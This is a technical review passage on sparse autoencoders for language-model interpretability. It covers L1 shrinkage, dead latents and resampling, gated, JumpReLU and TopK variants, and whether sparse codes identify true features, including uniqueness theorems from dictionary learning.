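The fall in error is weak evidence of shrinkage, since the TopK error also fell by almost two thirds. A single-step encoder gives imperfect values with or without a penalty, so re-optimising them can reduce the error in either case. The direction of the change is stronger evidence, because the L1 values rose by nearly a quarter on average, while the TopK values moved up about as much as they moved down.

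Before refinement, the L1 SAEs in Bal's main comparison had an average error of 0.0143 at this sparsity, compared with 0.0106 for TopK. Applying the table's percentages to those averages gives errors after refinement of about 0.0013 for L1 and 0.0037 for TopK, so inaccurate values could account for all of L1's disadvantage in this toy setting.

In language models, shrinkage doesn't fully explain why L1 SAEs perform worse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, refining the latents' values closed only part of the gap between the ReLU and TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the encoder and decoder directions of an L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to their gated SAE remained. They conclude that the gated SAE had also learned better directions, and correcting the values of a finished L1 dictionary doesn't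 improve its directions.

### How latents die

An SAE can also waste part of its dictionary on dead latents. If a latent's direction adds nothing to what the other latents capture, the L1 penalty keeps lowering its score, and a large or noisy update can push the score below zero on every input. The latent then receives no gradient, so it stays dead. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents depended on the training settings. They listed a high learning rate, small batches, repetitive data and long training among the causes.

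Latents can also die without an L1 penalty. A TopK latent whose activation is never among the $k$ largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, up to 90% of the latents in a TopK SAE died when training included no countermeasures. The L1 SAEs in the same paper, which were trained with countermeasures, generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs.

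Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling them, which means restarting them in directions where they might be useful. They did this after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 training steps, out of a million in total:

1. Find every latent that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with twice the loss is four times as likely to be drawn.
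4. Scale the drawn input to length one and make it the latent's new dictionary direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder template the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the live templates, and set its bias to zero.
6. Clear the running averages of past gradients that the optimiser stores for these weights.

The third step directs new latents towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. The short template in the fifth step makes them fire only weakly at first, so they disturb the rest of the dictionary less. Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that looked interpretable, but it also caused spikes in the loss, and training diverged when resampling was too frequent.

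*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used two other remedies. It initialized each encoder template parallel to its decoder direction, and it added a loss term that gives dead latents a gradient. The 512 dead latents with the highest scores are used to reconstruct the error left by the active latents, and 1/32 of the squared error of that reconstruction is added to the loss. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

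### What dead latents do to the activity rate

As in the wide dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, dead latents lower the activity rate without separating anything. If a share $\delta$ of the $m$ latents is dead, the activity rate among live latents is

$$\frac{\mathrm{L0}}{m\,(1 - \delta)}.$$

The correction can reverse a comparison. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) compares a gated SAE with a design half as wide, whose latents can be negative as well as positive. The researchers trained both on activations from SmolLM3-3B, an open language model, and resampled dead latents every 12,500 steps. The table shows activity rates calculated from their results at one sparsity level, on the output of a feed-forward block.

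| SAE of Wieciech and colleagues | Latents | Dead | L0 | Activity rate, all latents | Activity rate, live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 32,768 | 83.5% | about 121 | 0.37% | 2.2% |
| Sign-aware gated | 16,384 | below 0.01% | about 121 | 0.74% | 0.74% |

The two SAEs use the same number of latents per token, but the gated SAE's activity rate is half the other's when all latents are counted and three times the other's when only live latents are counted. The sign-aware SAE reconstructs the activations slightly better.

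Dead latents are hard to count because a rare latent can look dead in a small sample. If a latent fires at random on one token in a million, it has a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 100,000 tokens, but almost no chance of never firing in ten million. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies JumpReLU SAEs to a model of disease histories, separately reports the number of dead latents, the share of latents that fire at least once, and L0, so readers can tell a sparser code from a dictionary with more unused entries.

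### Choosing latents and estimating values separately

In an L1 SAE, one number determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly it activates. Several designs from 2024 separate the two. In the formulas below, $w_i$ is a latent's encoder template and $z_i$ is its score, $w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}})$ plus a bias.

**Gated SAEs** compute two scores from the same template:

$$f_i = \mathbf{1}\big[w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{gate}} > 0\big]\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i^{\text{mag}}\big)$$

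The first factor, the gate, is 1 or 0 and determines whether the latent fires. The second factor sets the latent's value, with its own learned scale $e^{r_i}$ and bias. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's score. The penalty shrinks this score, but only the score's sign affects the output. Because a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a second reconstruction error to the loss, computed from the gate scores and a frozen copy of the decoder. This error trains the gates to open for latents that help reconstruct the input.

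**JumpReLU SAEs** use one score and a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent:

$$f_i = z_i\, H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

Here $H$ is a step function that is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. In the earlier example, a bias of −0.35 removed the Japanese latent's false score of 0.3 but cut a true score of 1.0 to 0.65. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.35 removes the false score and leaves the true one at 1.0. It would also remove a genuine score of 0.3, so weak features can still be missed. A gated SAE whose two scores share a template, as above, has the same form as a JumpReLU SAE but is trained differently.

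**TopK SAEs** compare the latents with each other:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the encoder keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents for each input, the effective threshold varies between inputs. This produces sparsity without a penalty that pulls the surviving values towards zero. But a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one, even if most of them contribute little.

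**BatchTopK SAEs** relax this limit. For a batch of $n$ inputs, numbered by $b$, they keep the $nk$ largest scores in the whole batch:

$$f_i^{(b)} = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_i^{(b)}\big) & \text{if } z_i^{(b)} \text{ is among the } nk \text{ largest in the batch} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and two inputs have the scores (1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0). TopK keeps the two highest scores from each input, including the 0.2. BatchTopK keeps the four highest across both inputs: 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 from the first and 0.5 from the second. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per token, with the fewest on the marker that begins a text. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, equal to the smallest surviving value averaged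 over many batches, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

### What the newer designs gained

The main gain in 2024 was better reconstruction from the same number of active latents, or equally good reconstruction from fewer. Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions equally well. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents to equalise training compute.

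Halving the activity did not clearly make the latents easier to interpret. Human raters, who mostly did not know which SAE a latent came from, scored the gated latents 0.13 points higher than the L1 latents on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Part of the halving may reflect tiny activations in the L1 SAE that raise its L0 but contribute little to its reconstructions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that simply pruning these might close some of the gap.

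TopK SAEs also reconstructed better than L1 SAEs at equal L0 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and the gap grew with dictionary width. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU SAEs matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs and had few dead latents without resampling. However, both designs produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 of 131,072, but each one adds more than 0.1 to the average L0.

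BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, it also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level Bussmann and colleagues tried. However, it preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, with 16 active latents. They did not measure interpretability.

### Where L1 training is still in use

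Many recent studies have switched away from the L1 penalty. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK specifically to avoid shrinkage, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains. In the documentation for training libraries, L1 is now more of a simple starting point. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs* uses a plain ReLU for simplicity but notes that modern SAEs often use JumpReLU or BatchTopK, and Karvonen recommends BatchTopK as the default in another library.

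Researchers still use L1 training when they train an SAE for their own model or task. Besides the aircraft study described earlier, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used an L1 SAE with 16,384 latents to try to correct a language model's errors. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) trained a separate L1 SAE for each attention head it studied, with a loss that also penalises large encoder biases and so limits how far the biases can fall. Theorists also still analyse L1 SAEs, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does so alongside TopK SAEs. Gated SAEs, such as those of Wieciech and colleagues, keep an L1-style penalty on their gates.

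There is also new evidence that penalising the size of the values can be useful. Suppose an SAE has to reconstruct the vector $(1, 0)$. It can use one latent with direction $(1, 0)$ at a value of 1, or two latents, each at a value of 1, with directions $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, whose second entries cancel. If $k$ is at least 2, training a TopK SAE doesn't favour the first solution. An L1 penalty does, because the values sum to 1 instead of 2.

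*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that when one direction accounts for most of the variance in a model's activations, TopK SAEs trained from different random starts split that direction among different sets of latents. On GPT-2, only 6.4% of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions had a close match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss raised this to 94.9%, while average L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and reconstruction error hardly changed. Two dictionaries can therefore have almost the same activity rate and reconstruction error but differ greatly in how reproducible their most influential latents are.

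## The argument that sparse codes keep factors apart

The idea that a sparse code separates the factors behind its input predates SAEs and grew out of vision research in the 1990s. It depends on assumptions about the data that can't be tested by measuring an activity rate.

### Sparse codes for images

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions, orientations and scales. They described an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions, which correspond to an SAE's dictionary directions. They chose the basis functions and the weights to minimise the reconstruction error plus a cost on the weights. One of the three costs they tried was the absolute value, which is the L1 penalty. They found the weights for each image with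 an iterative procedure rather than a ReLU encoder, and the weights could be negative.

Olshausen and Field wanted a code whose weights are statistically independent. The entropies of the individual weights always add up to at least the entropy of the whole code, and the two are equal only if the weights are independent. If the code keeps the information in the image, lowering the individual entropies therefore brings the weights closer to independence. A weight that is nearly always close to zero has low entropy, so making the code sparse is one way to lower the individual entropies. Whether this works depends on the images, and Olshausen and Field conjectured that any natural image can be described with a few descriptors from a large set.

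Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on small patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Most of the basis functions became short edges at various orientations and scales, much like the responses of the cells. The same method recovered the components of three sets of artificial images, including one set whose components overlapped. The artificial images satisfied the conjecture because Olshausen and Field had built them from rarely active components.

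*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) looks more closely at codes with more basis functions than the input has dimensions, as in a wide SAE. The basis functions overlap, so many combinations can produce the same image. The sparsity penalty selects a combination that uses only the basis functions needed for that image.

### From sparse to disentangled

In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) combined ReLU units with an L1 penalty on their activations and explicitly connected sparsity to disentanglement. They argued that dense codes are "highly entangled" because nearly every change to the input alters most of the entries. When a code is sparse and also robust, slightly changing the input leaves mostly the same entries nonzero. Their networks were deep classifiers, some of them pre-trained as autoencoders, rather than SAEs in the present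 sense.

A dense code can still keep factors apart. For example, a code for photographs might have one entry each for brightness, contrast and camera tilt. All three are nonzero for almost every photograph, but brightening the picture changes only the brightness entry. A code is entangled if its entries each depend on several factors, which can happen whether few or many entries are nonzero.

The argument that sparse codes keep factors apart depends heavily on the codes being robust to small changes in the input. A code could give every input its own random set of 20 active latents out of 4,096. It would be very sparse, but the smallest change in the input would replace nearly all of the active latents. Even if the active set is stable, each latent in it may still respond to several factors.

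Glorot and colleagues tested how much sparsity a network can tolerate. They trained 200 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with L1 coefficients from 0 to 0.01. The error on new digits stayed about the same until roughly 85% of the activations were zero. The experiment measured accuracy rather than disentanglement, and a network can classify digits well without having separate units for, say, slant and stroke thickness. The sparsity was also mild by SAE standards, since 15% of units active is about 30 times the activity rate of an SAE with 20 of 4,096 latents active.

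Accuracy did not simply follow sparsity either. In another experiment, Glorot and colleagues predicted the star ratings of restaurant reviews from the words in them.

| Network of Glorot and colleagues | Share of zeros | Error in predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer (word vectors only) | 99.4% | 0.885 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 28.9% | 0.807 |
| ReLU, three hidden layers | 53.9% | 0.746 |
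| Tanh, three hidden layers | 0% | 0.774 |

The sparsest representation gave the worst predictions, and a deep network whose representation had no zeros beat a shallow one whose representation was 29% zeros. ReLU beat tanh at equal depth, but the two functions differ in more than how sparse their outputs are.

### What the argument assumes

A sparse code can recover a network's features only if those features are sparse and combine by addition. The sparsest code that reconstructs the activations accurately must also be the one that uses the true features.

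There is decent evidence that many features of text are rare. For example, only 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data were in Arabic script. They looked for sparse features because of a long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables are sparse, but they admitted that little is known about which features language models contain. But other factors are always present. Every token has a position in its text, and every photographed object has an orientation and a level of lighting.

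Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give some evidence that a model's representations add. They passed a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both through a vision model. The sum of the representations of the two single pictures was close to the representation of the combined one. Over ten such cases, the match was significantly better than a baseline comparing the two single pictures with each other. Adding the raw pixels did not show this effect.

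However, adding concept vectors can't distinguish all scenes. A blue triangle with a red square and a blue square with a red triangle contain the same four concepts, so both scenes have the same sum. Klindt and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also note that some factors, such as an object's pose, may not fit a straight direction in activation space, because an object that turns far enough returns to its original orientation.

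Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which the sparsest accurate code is the true one. Results from older research on disentanglement don't carry over directly to dictionary learning because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, that research generally assumes no more factors than dimensions, while dictionary learning assumes more. Even with two factors and two dimensions, though, an L1 penalty can favour the wrong code.

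### Rotating the axes

Take two factors with strengths $e_1$ and $e_2$, represented along two perpendicular directions. A code could use those directions, or it could use a pair rotated by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{e_1 + e_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

Both codes reconstruct the input perfectly, but the rotated one is fully entangled, since $u$ and $v$ each depend equally on both factors. Because the reconstruction error is zero for both codes, the L1 penalty determines which has the lower loss.

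If the factors occur one at a time with strength 1, the true axes give codes like $(1, 0)$, with an L1 norm of 1. The rotated axes turn this into $(0.71, 0.71)$, with an L1 norm of 1.41, so the penalty favours the true axes. Olshausen and Field used the same geometry to explain why their sparseness penalty, among codes of equal Euclidean length, is lowest for codes that lie along an axis.

The result changes if both factors are always present, independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The average absolute value of each factor is 0.5, so the mean L1 on the true axes is 1. On the rotated axes, the L1 of any input is

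$$|u| + |v| = \sqrt{2}\,\max(|e_1|, |e_2|).$$

The larger of the two absolute values averages 2/3, which gives a mean L1 of 0.94.

| How the factors occur | Mean L1, true axes | Mean L1, rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, strength 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both always present, uniform on [−1, 1] | 1 | 0.94 |

The penalty is now lower for the mixed code. The comparison also holds for ReLU latents, which can't be negative, if each axis has one latent for positive values and another for negative values. Two of the four latents are then active on almost every input, whichever axes the code uses. Both codes have an L0 of 2 and an activity rate of 50%, so neither measure distinguishes the separated code from the mixed one.

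Features in a language model are usually much rarer than this, but rarity helps only if they also occur separately. Suppose each factor is uniform on [−1, 1] when present and absent otherwise. The rotated axes then have a lower mean L1 than the true axes if both factors are present on more than about 78% of the inputs that contain either one. This threshold does not depend on how rare the factors are. Two features that occur only on the same 1% of tokens have a mean L1 of 0.0100 on the true axes and 0.0094 on the rotated ones, so the penalty still favours mixing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* states that if two features always occur together in the data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. An L1 penalty adds the assumption that the true axes have the lowest mean L1, which is false in this case.

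Olshausen and Field note that a sparsity cost is equivalent to a prior under which the weights are independent and follow a particular distribution, which for L1 has a sharp peak at zero. Factors that spread evenly between −1 and 1 don't fit this prior, and a rotation can bring the data closer to it.

### Nonnegativity without sparsity

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, found the same pattern in trained networks. They trained networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent factors, each always present and uniformly distributed. Sparsity penalties of various strengths did not separate the factors. They explain that two uniform factors fill a square, while the points with a given L1 norm form a diamond, so the square fits best when turned by 45 degrees, which mixes the factors. When they trained autoencoders on six categories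 that occurred one at a time, an L1 penalty did separate the categories.

They therefore attribute the disentangling effect of ReLUs to nonnegativity, not sparsity. Their theory combines nonnegativity with a penalty on energy, the average squared activity of the neurons. Suppose a neuron's activity is a linear function of factors that range from −1 to 1. A neuron that tracks one factor needs a baseline of 1 to avoid going negative. A neuron that mixes two factors with weights 0.8 and −0.6 varies just as much, but it can fall to 1.4 below its baseline, so the baseline has to be 1.4. For uniform factors, the energies are

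$$\tfrac13 + 1^2 = 1.33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac13 + 1.4^2 = 2.29.$$

Whittington and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, every linear representation with the lowest energy has neurons that each respond to at most one factor. The activations of these neurons are above zero on nearly every input, so the code is both dense and disentangled, which contradicts the claim that dense codes are entangled.

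The proof gives only limited support to SAEs. Whittington and colleagues also had a theorem for networks that receive only mixtures of the factors as input, which they corrected after another researcher found an error. The corrected theorem requires the neurons to be linear functions of the factors. Their counterexample without this condition uses four ReLU neurons that carry the positive and negative parts of $u$ and $v$. Every neuron mixes both factors, yet the total energy is 2/3, half that of the best linear representation.

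An SAE's latents are nonlinear in the same way, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Using the positive and negative parts of $e_1$ and $e_2$ instead would also give an energy of 2/3. The separated and mixed codes then have the same energy, but the mixed one has a lower L1 penalty. Nonlinear networks did separate the factors in Whittington and colleagues' simulations, but the evidence for such networks is only empirical.

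*Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes that the factors in the data are themselves sparse. It proves that nonnegativity and an energy constraint then lead to neurons that each respond to one factor. With too few neurons, the optimal representation is distributed across them instead.

### Sparse does not mean non-overlapping

People often picture a sparse code as one in which different inputs use different latents. How far this is true depends on how activity is distributed across the dictionary. If latent $i$ has firing frequency $p_i$, the average overlap between two randomly chosen inputs is

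$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^2.$$

If each input activates 20 of 4,096 latents at random, each latent is active on 20/4,096 of inputs, and two inputs share an average of $20^2/4{,}096$, or about 0.1, active latents. Most pairs of inputs therefore share none.

Now suppose that ten of the latents fire on half of all inputs. They contribute 5 active latents per input on average, and the other 4,086 supply the remaining 15. L0 is still 20 and the activity rate is still 0.49%, but the average overlap is

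$$10 \times 0.5^2 + \frac{15^2}{4{,}086} \approx 2.6.$$

That is about 26 times as much, and the ten frequent latents account for nearly all of it. Because the formula squares each frequency, a few common latents can dominate the total. If an L0 of 100 were spread evenly over a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the average overlap would be 0.08. The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B contained at most about 78 latents that fire on 10% of tokens, and that many would add 0.78.

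Even low overlap would not show that a code keeps factors apart. Suppose each image shows one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, all combinations are equally common, and each colour and shape has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Each activation vector is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction. A code that separates colour from shape needs 20 latents, two of which are active on each image. A wider dictionary could instead have 100 latents, one for each combination, such as "red triangle".

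| | Separate latents | Combination latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of latents | 20 | 100 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Activity rate | 10% | 1% |
| L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average overlap | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The combination code does at least as well on every measure in the table, but it entangles colour and shape. Changing the colour in the separated code leaves the shape latent unchanged, whereas changing either the colour or the shape in the combination code turns off the active latent and turns on a different one. A ReLU encoder can compute the combination code exactly if its templates are twice as long as the dictionary directions and its biases are −1.41.

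In this example, the sparsest accurate code is not the true one. A wide dictionary makes this possible, since with only 20 latents, most combinations could not have their own. As more factors combine, the number of combinations soon exceeds the size of any dictionary, but an SAE could still give latents to the most common ones. Leaving some combinations out of training is one way to detect latents for combinations. If the dictionary has no latent for red triangles, the encoder just described outputs all zeros on a red triangle, while the separated code reconstructs it perfectly.

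### The one-neuron counterexample and squared error

The combination latents at least respond to related things, but a sparse code may also group unrelated ones. The loss for Bricken and colleagues' single on-off neuron was lower when it fired on two of the four mutually exclusive features (0.69) than when it fired on one (0.82).

Bricken and colleagues reply that training the SAE on squared error avoids this problem, and redoing the example with that loss supports them. Let the target be a vector with a 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for the others. If the neuron fires on one feature, the output matches the target when that feature is present and is otherwise the average of the other three targets. The squared error is 0 a quarter of the time and 2/3 the rest of the time, so its mean is 0.5. If the neuron fires on two features, the squared error is always 0.5, so the polysemantic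 neuron no longer has an advantage.

Unequal frequencies can further favor neurons that fire on a single feature. If one feature occurs 40% of the time and the others 20% each, a neuron that fires only on the common feature has a mean error of 0.40, compared with 0.47 for a neuron that fires on the common feature and one other.

A small L1 penalty also breaks the tie in the equal case, in favour of the monosemantic neuron. Suppose the decoder's directions have length one, and its offset supplies the output when the neuron is off. The neuron's value when it fires must then equal the distance between its "on" and "off" outputs, which is 1.15 for the neuron that fires on one feature and 1 for the neuron that fires on two. But the first fires on only a quarter of inputs and the second on half, so their mean penalties are 0.29λ and 0.50λ.

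This answers the one-neuron example well, but it doesn't help with colours and shapes, where the combination code already has zero squared error and a lower L1 penalty.

### The experimenter chooses the activity rate

Even if all the assumptions held, a low activity rate would still be weak evidence, because whoever trains the SAE largely sets the rate. A higher λ raises the thresholds and leaves fewer latents active. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes sparsity and dictionary size as cutoffs that the analysis imposes on a network. It contrasts these with the limits on detail that arise in the network's own training, and argues that a good analysis should match its cutoffs to those limits. An activity rate doesn't show whether the cutoffs match the limits.

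Activations that contain no features can also produce a low activity rate. If activation vectors consist of 512 independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the dictionary consists of 4,096 random directions, each latent's score follows a standard normal distribution. A bias of −2.58, the soft threshold for λ = 5.16, then leaves about 20 latents active, a rate of 0.49%, although there is nothing to disentangle. Doubling all the activations without changing λ would raise L0 from about 20 to about 400, because the threshold would be half as high relative to the scores.

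The random dictionary reconstructs only about 7% of the variance of its input, so L0 is more informative when reported with the reconstruction error. If an SAE reconstructs 90% of the variance with 20 latents, the activations must have some structure that the dictionary has captured.

Bricken and colleagues hoped to find the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error by minimising the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data. By this measure, some dictionaries with an L0 in the hundreds but a low reconstruction error scored better than sparser ones with a higher error, and the scores did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed. They ended up using several guides, including firing frequencies, reconstruction error and reading examples by hand.

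A comparison with a control would be stronger still, and Olshausen and Field included a simple one in 1996. They applied the same sparsity cost to their learned basis functions and to the random ones training had started from, then compared the kurtosis of the weights, which is higher when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. The kurtosis was 20 for the learned basis functions and 7 for the random ones. The random ones scored above zero partly because the cost itself pushes weights towards zero, so only the difference between the two can count as evidence of learning.

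For an SAE, the corresponding evidence would be a lower L0 than a control's at the same reconstruction error. This would show that the dictionary fits sparse structure in the activations, but not that its latents are the true factors. In the example of colours and shapes, the code with one latent per combination would pass this test more easily than the code with separate colour and shape latents, because it has half as many latents active.

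## What theorems say about when a sparse code is unique

A sparse code can identify a network's features only if no other code fits equally well. When the dictionary is known, uniqueness means that no activation vector has two sparse codes. In SAE training the dictionary is also unknown, so an entirely different dictionary might fit the data. Theorems guarantee uniqueness in both cases, but only under assumptions that often fail for language models.

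### Codes in a known dictionary

Suppose two different codes $a$ and $b$ give the same activation vector, so $Da = Db$. Then $D(a - b) = 0$, so some of the dictionary's directions, weighted by the nonzero entries of $a - b$, sum to zero. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can sum to zero with nonzero weights. The two codes must therefore have at least that many active entries in total, and if $a$ has fewer than half the spark, $b$ must have more than half. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, use this argument to prove that a code with fewer than spark/2 active entries is sparser than any other code for the same activation vector.

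The three evenly spaced directions in the plane have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel but all three sum to zero. The theorem therefore guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active entry. With two, uniqueness can fail because $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, so the same vector also has a code with one active entry. That second code has a coefficient of $-1$, which a ReLU can't produce. When all values are nonnegative, every vector in the plane has exactly one code with at most two active entries, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary for this SAE.

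Finding the spark of a large dictionary means searching through combinations of directions, which quickly becomes impractical. Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. Written $\mu$, it is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If $s$ directions cancel, scale the weights so that the largest is 1 and take the dot product of the sum with that direction. The direction itself contributes 1, and the others can offset at most $(s-1)\mu$, so $s$ must be at least $1 + 1/\mu$. Since the spark can't be smaller than this, a code with $k$ active entries is unique if

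$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

This is often called the Donoho–Elad condition. In *The Sparsity Gap*, Tropp credits Donoho and Huo with the first version, for dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases, and Gribonval and Nielsen with the extension to all dictionaries. Donoho and Elad then derived it from the spark. Bruckstein and colleagues add that when the dictionary is incoherent enough and the code is sparse enough, minimising the L1 norm among exact codes finds the same code as minimising the number of nonzero entries.

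With $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions, the coherence can't be lower than the Welch bound:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m - n}{n(m - 1)}}$$

For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence is 0.041. The condition then allows $k$ up to 12.6, so even a dictionary that reaches this bound has a guarantee for at most 12 active latents. The limit is lower for dictionaries with higher coherence.

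| Dictionary of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions | Coherence $\mu$ | Active latents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest coherence the bound allows | 0.041 | 12 |
| Random directions | about 0.23 | 2 |
| Any dictionary with two directions at a cosine of 0.5 | at least 0.5 | at most 1 |
| Any dictionary with two opposite directions | 1 | 0 |

SAEs normally use far more latents than the guarantee covers. For activation vectors with 768 entries, it covers at most 15 active latents, but Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use 40 out of 4,096. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, use 80 on Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet averaged fewer than 300 active latents.

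A code that fails the coherence condition can still be unique, because coherence gives only a lower bound on the spark. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a matrix of random Gaussian entries has a spark of $n + 1$ with probability 1. In 512 dimensions, that spark guarantees uniqueness for up to 256 active latents, whereas coherence guarantees it for only two.

### Why typical codes do better

A worst-case guarantee has to hold even for codes constructed as counterexamples. Tropp's example is a comb, a signal that is 1 at regular intervals and 0 elsewhere. A comb with 256 entries and a 1 at every sixteenth position is the sum of 16 single spikes and also the sum of 16 sine waves. A dictionary containing both spikes and waves therefore has two quite different codes for this comb, each with 16 active entries.

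Coincidences like this require finely tuned values. The vectors that 16 given directions can produce fill a 16-dimensional space, and the ones that another set of 16 can also produce usually fill only a smaller space inside it. A vector built from 16 directions with random values therefore almost never has a second code that uses 16 directions, just as a point chosen at random on a plane almost never lands on a particular line in it.

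Tropp makes this precise for active directions that are linearly independent, with values drawn from a continuous distribution. If a code has 40 active latents and the coherence is 0.041, any other code with 40 active latents must share at least 38 of them, and a code that shares none must have more than 110. At a coherence of 0.23, which is typical of random directions, the same formulas don't rule out any other code.

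Another result allows higher coherence but also assumes that the set of active latents is random and that the directions cover the space evenly. The sparsest code is then unique with high probability if its number of active latents is at most a constant times $n/\log m$. The ratio $n/\log m$ is about 62 in the running example, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant. Features in text don't occur in random sets. Korean and Japanese text may rarely appear together, but features for a topic and its subtopics are often present at once, and their directions are likely to overlap.

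### Recovering the dictionary

A code can be the unique sparsest one in its dictionary even when the dictionary is wrong. In the example of ten colours and ten shapes, the 100 combination directions have a coherence of 0.5, because pairs such as "red triangle" and "red square" share a colour. At that coherence, the Donoho–Elad condition covers codes with one active latent. The combination code has one active latent, so it is the unique sparsest code in its dictionary, even though it entangles colour with shape.

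Theorems about recovering the dictionary itself always leave some of its properties arbitrary, because the data stay the same if the latents are renumbered along with their directions, if a latent and its direction both change sign, or if one is rescaled to offset the other. Requiring directions of length one fixes the scale, and requiring nonnegative latents fixes the sign. For an L1 SAE with both constraints, only the order remains arbitrary.

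*Dictionary Identification* (Gribonval and Schnass, 2009) studies the L1 norm directly. It assumes as many directions as dimensions, no noise, and codes whose entries are independently active with probability $p$ and Gaussian when active. Given plenty of data, the directions may overlap somewhat, as long as the square root of the sum of each direction's squared cosines with all the others stays below $1 - p$. Rarer features can therefore overlap more.

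Under these assumptions, the true dictionary is a local minimum of the L1 norm with high probability if the number of training vectors is at least proportional to $n \log n$. Small changes to the dictionary then raise the norm, but a very different dictionary might still have a lower one. Gribonval and Schnass found no false minima in two-dimensional experiments and left open the case of dictionaries with more elements than the data has dimensions. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extends the local result to these dictionaries.

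Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, prove a stronger, global result, again for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. They assume that each latent is active independently with the same small probability and that its values are random and symmetric around zero. Given on the order of $n \log n$ samples, any dictionary that reproduces the data must match the true one, up to order and scale, if none of its latents fires more often than the most frequently active true latent.

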